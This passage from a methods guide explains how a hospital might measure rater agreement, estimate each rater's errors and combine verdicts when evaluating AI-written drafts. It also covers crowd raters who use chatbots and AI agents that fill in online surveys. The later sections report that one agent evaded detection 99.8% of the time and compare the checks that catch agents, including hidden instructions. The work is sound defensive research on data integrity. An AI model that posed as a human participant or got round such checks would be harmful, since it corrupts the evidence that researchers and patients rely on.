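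- chance agreement = ½ × 4 × 0.94 × 0.06 = 0.113
- AC1 = (0.92 − 0.113) / (1 − 0.113) = 0.91

| Coefficient | How raters guess | 90 accepted, 2 rejected | 46 accepted, 46 rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | At their own usual rates | 0.29 | 0.84 |
| Randolph's kappa | Equally often for each verdict | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Gwet's AC1 | Only sometimes, and less when verdicts bunch together | 0.91 | 0.84 |

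Gwet has a good argument against Cohen's kappa. Suppose each physician correctly judges 96% of good drafts and 96% of bad ones, and their mistakes are independent. They will agree on about 92% of drafts regardless of how many are good. But kappa will be 0.85 if half the drafts are good, 0.51 if 95% are and 0.30 if 98% are. If the vendor improved its software, kappa would fall even though the physicians were judging just as well. The hospital therefore shouldn't compare kappas from different sets of drafts.

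AC1 has the opposite weakness. Two raters who accept 94% of drafts at random, without reading any, will agree 88.7% of the time. Their Cohen's kappa is 0, their Randolph's kappa is 0.77 and their AC1 is 0.87. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* points out that AC1's chance agreement can't exceed 0.5 even if some raters answer completely at random.

Gwet illustrates the paradox with two raters who classified 125 people and agreed on 94.4% of them. One rater put two people in the rare category, and the other put five others there. Scott's pi, a close relative of kappa, was slightly negative, which Gwet considers absurd for such consistent raters. But if the rare category were "dangerous advice", a hospital would have good reason to worry that the raters never agreed on a case of it.

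The choice of coefficient matters. *Liberal-Conservative Hierachies of Reliability Estimators* (2024) cites a comparison in which 20 coefficients gave significantly different results on the same data. According to *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, a high AC1 also should not be given the labels, such as "substantial", that people attach to values of kappa. For two raters and two verdicts, the hospital can report the four counts so that readers can calculate the coefficient they prefer.

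### When nearly every score is 4 or 5

Piccioli, Santin and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgments to Issues*, had a language model pick out the legal questions in Italian tax-court judgments and summarise how the court answered each one. Two experts with doctorates in tax law independently rated the results for the same 28 legal questions from 1 to 5, and most scores were 4 or 5.

| What the experts rated | Identical scores | Weighted kappa | AC2 |
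|---|---|---|---|
| How general the question was | 64.3% | 0.40 | 0.93 |
| Form of the summary | 78.6% | −0.11 | 0.98 |
| Statement of the outcome | 100% | undefined | 1.00 |

AC2 is a version of AC1 that gives partial credit when two ratings are close but not identical. With the weights used here, a difference of one point counts as 94% agreement, so two experts who never differ by more than a point are bound to get a high AC2 score.

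Piccioli and colleagues consider kappa uninformative for such data and prefer AC2, but their figures for the form of the summaries support both coefficients. The experts' average scores were 4.86 and 4.93, their scores never differed by more than a point, and they scored 22 summaries identically. These figures are possible only if one expert gave four summaries a 4, the other gave two others a 4, and all the remaining scores were 5. The experts therefore agreed that the summaries were well written, as AC2 indicates, but disagreed completely about which were less well written, as kappa indicates.

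A developer who wants to know whether the summaries are good enough can rely on that agreement if the experts would have noticed bad ones. The developer can't tell this from the scores, because neither expert thought any summary in the set was bad. The hospital can add some deliberately weakened drafts to its own set and check that they score lower.

### Estimating each rater's errors

Agreement coefficients describe a group. To find out which raters are reliable, an evaluator can use a method from Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. They wanted to know how often different observers made mistakes in patients' records when the true answers were unavailable. Their method goes round in a circle:

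1. Guess the correct verdict on each draft, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as true and count how often each rater departs from them.
3. Work out the verdicts again, giving more weight to raters with low error rates. Each verdict is now a probability.
4. Use these probabilities to recalculate the error rates, and repeat until the numbers settle.

Suppose Dr Abel, Dr Brandt and Dr Costa each judge whether 200 drafts are good or bad. They all agree on 107. Dr Abel is outvoted on 17, Dr Brandt on 29 and Dr Costa on 47. To keep the arithmetic short, this example assumes that good and bad drafts are equally common and that each doctor misjudges both kinds at the same rate. The full method estimates how common each kind is and gives every rater one error rate for good drafts and another for bad ones.

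The majority vote puts Dr Abel's error rate at 17 / 200, or 8.5%, Dr Brandt's at 14.5% and Dr Costa's at 23.5%. Now consider a draft on which Dr Abel stands alone. Either Dr Abel is right and the other two are wrong, or the reverse:

- Dr Abel right: 0.915 × 0.145 × 0.235 = 0.031
- Dr Abel wrong: 0.085 × 0.855 × 0.765 = 0.056

The chance that Dr Abel is right is 0.031 / (0.031 + 0.056), or 36%. The method therefore no longer counts these 17 drafts as certain errors by Dr Abel, and it attributes part of the error to the other two doctors.

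| Stage | Dr Abel's errors | Dr Brandt's errors | Dr Costa's errors | Chance that Dr Abel is right when outvoted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 8.5% | 14.5% | 23.5% | 36% |
| After one round | 8.9% | 16.9% | 27.8% | 44% |
| When the numbers settle | 5% | 20% | 30% | 67% |

The method's final result favours Dr Abel's judgement over that of the other two. This is possible because how often the doctors agree depends on how accurate they are. Two doctors agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent, the final error rates imply that Dr Abel and Dr Brandt should agree on 0.95 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.20, or 77%, of drafts, and they do. The three pairs of doctors give three such equations, enough to solve for three error rates. Error rates of 95%, 80% and 70% would fit equally well, so the evaluator also has to assume that the doctors are right more often than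 wrong.

### Shared mistakes

The equations hold only if the clinicians' errors are independent, but six of the nine who judged the 100 drafts followed an outdated guideline and misjudged the same 15. The other three each made five mistakes of their own.

| Clinicians | True error rate | Dawid-Skene estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The six with the outdated guideline | 15% | 0% |
| The three with the current guideline | 5% | 20% |

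The six always form the majority, so the method's first guess treats them as perfect, and further rounds only confirm it. The method makes the minority look worse because their correct ratings differ from the majority's. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) gives the general reason, which is that once raters' errors may depend on one another in any way, their ratings no longer determine their error rates. A researcher can at best find a range for those rates.

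Measuring how often raters make the same mistakes requires correct answers. Researchers have recently done this with LLM judges on test sets that have trusted labels. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were wrong on 51 items (5.1%). If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong together on fewer than one item.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, express the loss as an effective number of judges:

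effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × average correlation between errors)

Their ten small open-weight judges had an average correlation of 0.206, so they provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges (10 / [1 + 9 × 0.206]). Even though GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91% to 93% of one test set, their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three provided only as much information as 1.4 independent judges.

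Clinicians may share more or fewer errors than language models do, so a mixed panel is still an obvious precaution. When Hossain and colleagues added five weaker model judges to six leading ones, the effective number of independent judges rose from 1.9 to 3.8. But the majority vote of all eleven was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less than the 93.3% for the three leading judges alone. The hospital should therefore recruit clinicians with different training only if they also pass its test.

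Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to look for errors that raters share. For the hospital, two outside specialists could check a random sample of 50 drafts against current guidelines, including drafts on which the panel was unanimous. *JABER* (2026), a method for checking labels from people and AI, treats agreement among judges as a sign that either the label is right or the judges share a bias. The hospital should also treat both explanations as possible until the specialists have finished.

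### Carelessness, an unclear brief or a difference of opinion

If the panel's agreement is low, the hospital needs to know why before it replaces anyone. Carelessness, an unclear brief and genuine differences of opinion produce somewhat different patterns in the ratings.

| Check | Carelessness | Unclear brief | Difference of opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same draft, weeks later | Verdict often changes | Verdict may change on borderline drafts | Verdict usually stays the same |
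| Written reason | Missing, or doesn't fit the draft | Raters apply different versions of the rule | Raters accept the same facts and rule but weigh them differently |
| Agreement between raters | Low with everyone | Low among most raters on the same criterion | High within groups, lower between them |

Repeated items help show whether clinicians disagree because of slips or because of lasting differences. Two clinicians who have the same opinions and slip equally often should agree with each other about as often as each agrees with their own earlier verdicts. If clinicians repeat 90% of their own verdicts and agree with one another 89% of the time, slips alone could explain the disagreement. If they agree with one another only 75% of the time, they must differ in something more lasting, such as their opinions or their reading of the brief.

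Experts can be inconsistent in their own judgments. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists diagnosed the same breast biopsies twice. In cases of atypia, a borderline finding, they repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. In another study they cite, agreement on such cases was 48%. Much of the apparent disagreement between pathologists could therefore be each pathologist's own inconsistency. Nobody can tell whether the same is true of the physicians in HealthBench, because none of them judged a case twice.

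The six repeats per physician in *CQA-Eval* were too few to measure consistency precisely. A physician who repeats five verdicts out of six could have a true repeat rate anywhere from 36% to almost 100%. With 36 out of 40, the range is about 76% to 97%. At four minutes a draft, 40 repeats take each clinician less than three hours. The hospital should wait several weeks before showing the repeats and mix them with new drafts, since a clinician who remembers the first verdict will look more consistent than they are. The planted errors are still necessary because a clinician who accepts every draft will be perfectly consistent.

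Comparing groups of raters can show where they disagree but not who is right. The nine clinicians agreed more within their two groups than between them because of an old guideline, but a dispute about how cautious a reply should be could have produced the same pattern. The hospital would have to ask the clinicians for their reasons to identify the cause.

Some studies build a test of the brief into the task. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs*, Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues (2026) asked 24 linguistics students to sort sentences from recorded talks by whether they expressed an emotion, judged a person's behaviour or assessed a thing. Students could also choose "Ambiguous" if more than one category fitted, or "Uncertain". If most raters call the same sentences ambiguous, the categories overlap and the scheme needs revising. The students' agreement was low, which may have been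 because the categories overlapped, because the students were beginners or because they were not native speakers of English. The study had no comparison group to separate these causes.

### Asking raters to review their own reasons

*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) has the most careful method for separating annotators' mistakes from legitimate differences. Four annotators read 500 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first sentence made the second true, made it false or left it open. They could choose more than one answer but had to write a one-sentence reason for each, and they wrote 1,933 reasons in all.

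At least a month later, the same four annotators marked whether each reason made sense, including their own, without seeing who had written it. The researchers counted an answer as an error if everyone who had given it now rejected their own reason. In one pair, the first sentence said that a newspaper insert might cost as little as five or six cents, and the second said that inserts can cost as much as $5. One annotator had called the second sentence false because five cents isn't $5, but withdrew the answer on review, presumably after noticing that a minimum price doesn't rule out a higher one.

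| Answers kept | Alpha | Different answers per pair |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.35 | 1.76 |
| Those whose authors still accepted the reason | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| Those that most other annotators accepted | 0.69 | 1.28 |

Annotators rejected about 11% of their own reasons, so a good part of the original disagreement was error. But many pairs kept more than one answer after review, and the researchers had chosen these pairs because earlier annotators had disagreed on them. The jump to 0.69 is less impressive than it looks, because removing answers that colleagues reject almost always raises agreement. Colleagues can also be wrong, as when two of them accepted the faulty reasoning about the five cents after the annotator who wrote it had given it up.

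The review took each annotator about 15 hours, on top of 26 for the first round. The hospital could limit the review to drafts on which clinicians disagreed. This would miss mistakes the clinicians shared, but the outside specialists are already looking for those.

### Resolving disagreement or keeping it

Many evaluators treat disagreement as error and keep only the label that raters agree on after discussion, as the Mayo Clinic study did. This makes sense when the answer doesn't depend on who is asked. Whether two drugs interact is a matter of fact, for example, and a clinician who overlooked an interaction will usually welcome the correction. A single label also gives the evaluator a definite answer to score a system against.

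Other researchers regard disagreement as part of the result. Weber-Genzel and colleagues cite a project that collected 100 judgements on each of about 3,000 language items and found that people still disagreed on most of them. That alone doesn't prove that the minority had good reasons, since careless annotators would also produce a steady share of stray answers. Weber-Genzel and colleagues' own study is better evidence, because people stood by different answers after rereading the reasons. Borgohain and Mariathas add that if an evaluator keeps only one label, a system that gives the same answer as a thoughtful minority of physicians gets the same mark as one that is plainly wrong.

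How a study handles disagreement between experts can change a system's score. In Piccioli and colleagues' study of legal summaries, both experts read 20 of the 50 judgments, and they didn't always list the same legal questions. The system recovered 75.5% of the questions when those listed by either expert counted. It recovered 84.1% when a question from a judgment both experts had read counted only if both had listed it.

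Each common way of combining verdicts loses different information. A majority vote treats a five-to-four split the same as a nine-to-zero one, and is particularly bad at finding errors that are easy to miss. Suppose each of three clinicians independently has a 40% chance of spotting a dangerous interaction. At least one will spot it 78% of the time, but two or more will do so only 35% of the time. The majority vote is worse than a single clinician here because anyone who spots the interaction alone is outvoted.

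Averaging ratings hides how much raters disagree. If half the patients rate a draft 5 for clarity and half rate it 1, the average is 3, the same as for a draft that everyone rates 3. Some readers of the first draft may need a different version, while the second draft needs rewriting for everyone.

Discussion can correct an oversight that voting and averaging would leave in place. But a senior doctor may persuade the others by rank, and the final label doesn't show who changed their mind or why. The hospital can reduce both problems by saving the original verdicts and circulating written reasons without names before anyone meets.

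For correctness and risk warnings, the hospital should follow up every error a clinician reports, even if the others missed it. A second clinician checks the stated reason against the guideline or drug reference. If the source confirms the error, it counts regardless of the vote. If the sources conflict or leave room for judgement, the hospital records the draft as disputed. Patients' opinions on clarity don't need this check, so the hospital can report how many patients gave each answer.

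The hospital can then check whether the disputed drafts affect its decision. Suppose the clinicians confirm dangerous errors in nine of A's drafts and two of B's, but still disagree about three more of A's and four more of B's. A then has nine to twelve dangerous drafts and B has two to six, so B is safer however the hospital settles the disputes.

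## Raters who use AI to do the rating

A patient who finds it dull to compare two AI-written drafts for a hospital can paste both into a chatbot, ask which is clearer and submit its answer. The hospital then records a language model's output as a patient's opinion. Using an LLM judge directly would have produced the same kind of rating for less money, and the hospital would have known that it came from a model.

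Inattentive clicking mostly pulls a comparison towards 50%, but chatbots can pull it towards the wrong system. Suppose patients prefer A's long drafts 45% of the time, while a popular chatbot prefers them 80% of the time. If 30% of patients hand the task to that chatbot, then

share for A = 0.70 × 45 + 0.30 × 80 = 55.5%

and the hospital buys the system its patients like less.

AI-assisted ratings would also look good. In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023), crowd workers summarised medical abstracts. The summaries that a detection program classed as AI-written kept more of the essential keywords than the others (40% against 31%) but were much more alike. Raters who consult the same chatbot will likewise tend to agree, so agreement can rise as the ratings reflect less human judgment. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated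 Contamination in Online Research*, a review, concludes that careful, coherent answers are no longer a reliable sign of good data.

AI can replace a rater's judgement when the rater consults a chatbot, a program poses as a participant, or the evaluators show raters an AI's suggestions.

### People who consult a chatbot

The best-known estimate of AI use by crowd workers is from June 2023. For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online tasks, $1 to summarise a medical abstract. They had trained a program to tell ChatGPT's summaries from ones that people wrote before ChatGPT existed. It attributed 33% to 46% of the new summaries to AI, depending on the confidence threshold. There were only 46 summaries, so the 95% intervals run from 20% to 61%. A month later, the same task on Prolific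 gave an estimate of about 33% to 35%.

Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, used a more ordinary task, a five-minute survey about drones and privacy with written and multiple-choice questions. In July and August 2025 they gave it to 50 people on Prolific and 49 on Mechanical Turk. They suspected AI use if someone copied the survey's text and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, pasted an answer to every written question, or admitted using AI. They suspected 8% of the people on Prolific and 83.7% of those on Mechanical Turk.

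Neither figure is precise. Four people out of 50 is consistent with a true rate of 2% to 19%. On Mechanical Turk, 40.8% of participants had closely related network addresses, so a few people may each have run several accounts. But *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* reports a similar rate for Prolific. Its researchers compared the keystrokes of 928 participants with their submitted text between May and July 2025 and found that about 9% had probably used AI or other outside help, despite measures to deter them. Those participants scored up to 1.5 standard deviations better than the rest.

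All these estimates depend on written answers, but raters often only have to click. A chatbot can save several minutes on a summary, but choosing between two short drafts may be quicker than copying them into a chatbot. Xu and Malkin's results suggest that many people used AI for the writing and then clicked through the rest without paying attention. Only 67.4% of suspected AI users passed a multiple-choice comprehension check that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all answered correctly, compared with 90.9% of the other participants.

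The 2023 figures are therefore weak evidence of how often patients would delegate a choice between two replies. Clinicians may be more tempted to use a chatbot, because finding errors in a long draft takes close reading that it would spare them. Asking raters to explain their choices in writing makes a chatbot tempting for everyone, but a rater who has a chatbot write the explanation may still have made the choice themselves.

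*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, nine of whom said they had used AI to fill in the survey. Of the 155, 100 had collected written answers from crowd workers. Among those 100, 58 had collected answers to evaluate model outputs, and 44 had noticed AI use. Of the 44, 28 counted unusually fast work as a sign of AI use, but Xu and Malkin's suspected AI users were, if anything, slower than the rest, with a median of about ten minutes against six.

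### Programs that pose as participants

An AI agent can open a survey in a browser and fill it in without help. In 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood built one that evaded detection 99.8% of the time, according to 404 Media's *A Researcher Made an AI That Completely Breaks the Online Surveys*. His experiment did not measure how often agents do this in real surveys.

*AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, from 2026, tried to count the AI agents among 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. It flagged 11% to 16% of respondents on Mechanical Turk and at most 1% on every other platform. The flagged responses looked more like those of old scripted bots, which fill in forms by fixed rules and give poor answers, than those of AI agents.

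Prolific, which sells access to participants, paid for the study and benefits from its low figures. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that the lead author and one other author work for Prolific, and that a third used to advise it. The study also relied on Prolific's own detection tool, which outside researchers can't examine. Westwood, who declined an invitation to take part, raised both points. The low figures may well be right, but they need independent confirmation.

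*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, also from 2026, is less reassuring. Between 6% and 41% of participants failed its AI tests, depending on which of seven platforms they came from. People whom the researchers tested in person failed 2.4% of the time. If people online fail by mistake equally often and the tests catch every agent, the share of agents is

(failure rate − 0.024) / (1 − 0.024)

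or about 4% to 40%. Distracted people at home probably fail more often than people in a laboratory, which would make the true shares lower. The two studies used different tests, so their figures don't directly contradict each other. Both found that the choice of platform matters a great deal.

Agents have also become cheap. In *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) had nine agents complete a survey that had paid people £0.75. Commercial services cost between 4 cents and $1.81 per survey, while three freely available models ran on a computer with a powerful graphics card for the price of the electricity. A count of AI use from early 2026 is therefore a poor guide to its use in 2027.

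The hospital is better protected than a public platform because it invites patients by name. A stranger can't easily enrol 50 AI agents, but a patient could still ask her browser's AI assistant to fill in the form.

### Suggestions from the evaluator's own AI

Some evaluators deliberately give raters AI help, hoping to save time. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested this in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* with 410 paid annotators, who labelled quotations from community discussions. In the main experiment, they labelled quotations about health and vaccination, choosing from 20 labels such as "mistrust or skepticism". Some annotators worked alone. Others saw labels suggested by GPT-4, either as text or already highlighted on the screen, and were free to ignore them. Five people labelled each quotation, and a label counted if at least three chose it.

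| Measure | Without suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per quotation | 54 seconds | 66 to 79 seconds |
| GPT-4's labels that at least three of five people chose | 40% | 81% to 87% |
| GPT-4's labels that all five people chose | 8% | 28% to 38% |

The suggestions saved no time, but annotators who saw them also had to answer an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. These annotators felt more confident and believed they understood the task better. Telling them that the suggestions came from AI did not noticeably weaken the effect.

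Schroeder and colleagues then scored GPT-4 as if the human labels were correct. They used F1, which is 1 if a model finds every label that people chose and adds none of its own. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against labels from people who had worked alone and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions as text. The score rose because people had moved towards the model's answers, not because the model had improved. The labels call for interpretation, so some annotators may have moved to better answers, but an evaluator still can't use those answers to find out how good GPT-4 is.

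Suggestions may do less harm where errors are easier to verify. Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024), in *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, gave annotators translations in which a program had already marked possible errors. Time per marked error fell from 71 seconds to 31, with no loss of quality and little sign that annotators accepted the marks without checking them. Part of the drop may be due to the time being averaged over more marked errors.

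How much AI assistance helps raters also depends on what the AI shows them. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, people checked facts in AI-written sentences. They relied too much on the AI when they saw its verdict, reasoning and confidence. Search results and quotations alone helped them without causing this over-reliance. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checking AI answers were faster with retrieved passages than with the full document and about as accurate, while an AI's explanations made them faster but less accurate.

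The benefit of evidence alone may not last. Jain and colleagues found that evidence stopped helping as raters gained practice, and that more leading forms of help began to do harm. They got their best result by letting the AI decide the cases where it was confident and giving the rest to people with search evidence. This combination was right 91.3% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone.

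The hospital's clinicians already have the guidelines to check against, but they should not see an AI's verdict first. If the hospital wants AI help to catch oversights, it can copy *PrivacyAlign* (2026), in which annotators had to submit their judgement and a reason before they saw an AI analysis, and could then revise their answers. The hospital should save both versions and use the first to measure clinicians' unaided judgement.

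### Asking, blocking and recording

Veselovsky and colleagues randomly assigned 720 Prolific workers to different ways of discouraging AI use in the summarising task. Some saw a direct request not to use it, some saw the abstract as an image so that they couldn't copy the text, and others couldn't copy or paste at all. The table gives the estimated share of AI-written summaries.

| Request | No obstacle | Text as an image | Copy and paste blocked |
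|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| "Do not use ChatGPT" | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

Each figure has a margin of roughly four to seven points, so small differences between them mean little. A request combined with an obstacle cut AI use by almost half. An indirect request to summarise the text "in your own words" had very little effect on it.

Xu and Malkin also asked 50 Prolific participants to promise not to use AI. They suspected none of them of using it, compared with four of the 50 who were not asked, but this difference could easily be chance. The request did stop some AI agents. Claude's browser agent completed 17 of 30 surveys without the request and none of 30 with it, though Perplexity's still completed seven. Adding a request takes almost no effort, and the hospital's brief already includes one. For patients, the request should also explain why they shouldn't use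 AI, since they may think a chatbot's opinion would be more useful than their own.

Blocking paste has worse side effects. When Xu and Malkin tried it on Mechanical Turk, 29.4% of participants gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" to a question about data. Another 13.7% sent no keystroke data, which suggests they had disabled the survey's script. Blocking also removes the best evidence of AI use, which is a record that the participant pasted text.

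Recording pastes and keystrokes keeps that evidence, but it needs a sensible threshold for flagging raters. In the conditions that allowed pasting, 30.7% of Xu and Malkin's participants copied or pasted something at least once, often for innocent reasons. Prolific's own tool checks more than 15 kinds of behaviour. Gordon (2026) gives its false-alarm rate as 0.6% in *Authenticity checks*, an article on the company's website. None of these records will show that a patient read the drafts aloud to a chatbot on her phone and then clicked on its answer herself.

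Asking raters afterwards whether they used AI catches few people. All of Xu and Malkin's Prolific participants denied using it, including those suspected of it. Xu and Malkin's browser agents disclosed AI use in 61 of 63 completed surveys, but Rilla and colleagues' agents, which were told to identify as human, rarely did.

### Telling agents from people

Gordon tested ways of detecting agents by having 125 people and five agents complete the same survey. Each agent made 25 attempts. The environment check looks for signs that software is controlling the browser, and reCAPTCHA is a Google service that scores how human a visit looks. The last column applies the results to 1,000 participants, of whom ten are agents.

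| Check | Agents caught | People wrongly flagged | Flagged among 1,000 participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prolific's environment check | 100% | 0% | 10 agents, 0 people |
| Mouse movements | 94% | 4% | 9 agents, 40 people |
| reCAPTCHA | 96% | 7% | 10 agents, 69 people |
| Visual illusions | 100% | 29% | 10 agents, 287 people |
| Attention questions | 32% | 14% | 3 agents, 139 people |

When agents are rare, most participants that an ordinary check flags are people. Excluding them could also bias the sample, because people with poor eyesight or an unsteady hand may be more likely to fail. The environment check looks far better, but Prolific sells it and wrote the test. It raised no false alarms among 125 people, but the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, or 30 people in the last column.

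Rilla and colleagues, who don't work for a platform, found that no single check caught all nine of their agents. A hidden instruction caught the five that ran on an open-source framework, reCAPTCHA caught two of the commercial ones, and a record of attempted pastes caught the other two. Each check caught those agents in all 40 runs, so the three together would have caught every run. But that combination is easy to choose with hindsight, new agents may evade it, and it would also flag people who paste for ordinary reasons.

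Written answers distinguished these agents from people better than timing or ratings did. The hospital could therefore ask patients to explain in one sentence why they preferred a reply, though this may lead a few to use AI. It shouldn't withhold payment or accuse anyone based on a flag alone.

Supervised sessions remove most of the need to detect AI use. Clinicians can rate in a room with the guidelines and no chatbot, and some patients can do so after an appointment. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* places supervised and identity-checked studies at lower risk, although this is a judgement and not a measured effect. Supervision takes staff time and excludes patients who can't travel. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) warns that strict controls can make participants more conscious of AI, and that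 people who expect AI to be present may change their behaviour.

### Peer prediction

If raters only click, there is no text to inspect, but their pattern of answers may still give them away. Peer prediction scores a rater by how much their answers reveal about other raters' answers to the same questions. A simple version for two-way choices is

score = agreement on the same question − agreement on different questions

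Subtracting the second term removes the credit raters would get for agreeing out of habit. A rater who always chooses the left-hand draft agrees with a colleague equally often whether or not the two are judging the same question, so the score is zero. For two raters, this is the same subtraction as in the numerator of kappa.

This version fails when two raters copy the same chatbot, because they agree on every question and get an excellent score. In *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) adapt the method by having the evaluator also ask a chatbot the questions. The second term then compares only questions on which the chatbot gave the same answer.

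For example, a chatbot chooses system A on half of the hospital's questions and system B on the other half. Patients choose the same system as the chatbot 70% of the time, which is also how often two patients agree with each other.

| Two raters | Same question | Any two questions | Simple score | Two questions with the same chatbot answer | Adapted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both judge for themselves | 70% | 50% | 0.20 | 58% | 0.12 |
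| Both copy the chatbot | 100% | 50% | 0.50 | 100% | 0 |
| One of each | 70% | 50% | 0.20 | 70% | 0 |

The two who copy the chatbot do best under the simple score, but copying scores zero under the adapted score because the evaluator already knows what the chatbot would answer. The patients keep a positive score because they agree about something that can't be predicted from the chatbot's answers. For them, the 58% is 0.7² + 0.3², the agreement expected on two unrelated questions from the same group.

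Zhang and colleagues tested the adapted method on 10,461 comparisons that Prolific workers had made between AI answers. They replaced some workers with simulated cheats, including some who copied GPT-4, and measured how often a real worker scored higher than a cheat. With the adapted method, this happened 85% of the time, compared with 65% to 70% for four other methods, including Dawid and Skene's. On three sets of judgements about offensive comments, the adapted method beat the best alternative by only one or two percentage points.

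Real cheats may be harder to catch than simulated ones. The method works best if the evaluator queries the same model the cheats used, and it can miss someone who reads the drafts and then mixes their own opinion with the chatbot's. It also needs many answers from each rater. The workers in the preference data each judged about 180 comparisons. The hospital's clinicians might judge that many, but a patient who rates five pairs won't provide enough answers.

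An honest rater can also score zero. If a clinician and a chatbot both give the right verdict on every draft, the clinician's answers add no information to the chatbot's. Zhang and colleagues intend the method for subjective questions, or for tasks where people are still the better judges, and warn that it could reward the wrong patterns if AI greatly surpasses people. A low score is therefore a reason to have the clinician rate some drafts under supervision, but not to drop the clinician from the panel.

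### How much AI use would change the result

Even if the hospital can't identify the patients who used a chatbot, it can work out how many it would take to reverse its conclusion. It has a few popular chatbots judge all the pairs. Let c be the share of pairs on which a chatbot prefers A, and d the share of patients who copied it. Then

patients' own share for A = (observed share − d × c) / (1 − d)

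If A's observed share is 55.5% and the chatbot chooses A 80% of the time (c), A's lead disappears when about 18% of patients copy the chatbot (d). This assumes that those patients would otherwise have chosen like the rest. If about 5% used AI, according to both the paste records and a supervised group, A's share without the copied choices is still about 54%. If the figure is 20%, the hospital should collect the ratings again under supervision before it buys A.

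## How many raters and how many texts

Three patients use a 1-to-5 scale to score the clarity of system A's and system B's replies to the same 100 questions. This gives the hospital 300 comparisons of A with B, but they are not independent, because each patient supplied 100 of them. If one patient likes bullet points and only A uses them, she will tend to favour A on every question. Giving her 100 more questions won't show whether other patients share her taste.

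The questions also repeat across ratings. If A answers a question about painkillers badly, all three patients will probably give that answer a low rating. The hospital therefore has two samples, one of patients and one of questions, and it wants a result that also holds for other patients and other questions.

### The standard error of a difference

For each patient and question, the hospital subtracts the score of B's reply from the score of A's. A patient who is harsh on everything is equally harsh on both, so harshness cancels out. Three kinds of variation remain:

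- Rater variance is how much patients differ in their average preference for A over B.
- Text variance is how much A's lead changes from one question to the next.
- Residual variance is everything else, such as one patient's reaction to one particular pair of replies.

If R raters each judge both systems on all T questions, then

variance of the average difference = rater variance / R + text variance / T + residual variance / (R × T)

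The square root of this is the standard error, the typical random error in A's measured lead. *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2017) gives an equivalent formula for this design and formulas for 14 others.

Let the three standard deviations be 0.4 for raters, 0.6 for texts and 0.8 for the residual, so that the variances are 0.16, 0.36 and 0.64. With three raters and 100 questions,

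standard error = √(0.16/3 + 0.36/100 + 0.64/300) = √0.059 = 0.24

Someone who treated the 300 comparisons as independent would get √(1.16/300), or 0.06, a quarter of the right figure.

| Raters | Questions | Comparisons | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 300 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 0.23 |
| 12 | 100 | 1,200 | 0.13 |

Asking ten times as many questions barely helps, because differences between the three raters account for 90% of the variance. Adding raters eventually stops helping too. With 100 questions, the standard error can't fall below 0.6/√100, or 0.06, however many raters take part. Psychology studies often have too few items to judge. Judd and colleagues cite a review of one research area in which the average study had 80 participants but only 12 targets. They advise adding to whichever sample is smaller if the variances are similar.

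### When a small panel is enough

Now let the three raters be clinicians who score relevance, with the same standard deviations. On average, the first puts A ahead by 0.7 points, the second puts A ahead by 0.3, and the third puts B ahead by 0.1. A's overall lead is 0.3. If the hospital only wants to know what these three clinicians think, the rater term drops out:

standard error = √(0.36/100 + 0.64/300) = 0.08

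A's lead is almost four times this standard error, so the three clinicians would very probably favour A on new questions too. But the lead is only 1.25 times the full standard error of 0.24, so a fourth clinician might well agree with the third, and the hospital can't conclude that clinicians in general favour A.

The narrower claim is enough if only the panel's own standard matters, if, for example, the same three clinicians must approve the system and check its replies after the purchase. It is also easier to defend for errors that a guideline can confirm, since those count whoever finds them, although another panel might find different ones. It is not enough for patients' preferences, or for a vendor who wants to advertise that clinicians prefer A. The hospital should choose between the two claims before it sees the ratings, because afterwards it will be tempted to choose the narrower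 one for its smaller margin of error.

### A difference worth detecting

The power of a study is the probability that it will find a statistically significant difference if a real difference of a given size exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. With a reasonable number of raters,

smallest difference detectable with 80% power ≈ 2.8 × standard error

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the usual 5% significance level, and 0.84, for the 80% chance of detecting a real lead. A study with twelve patients and 100 questions can therefore detect a lead of about 0.4 points.

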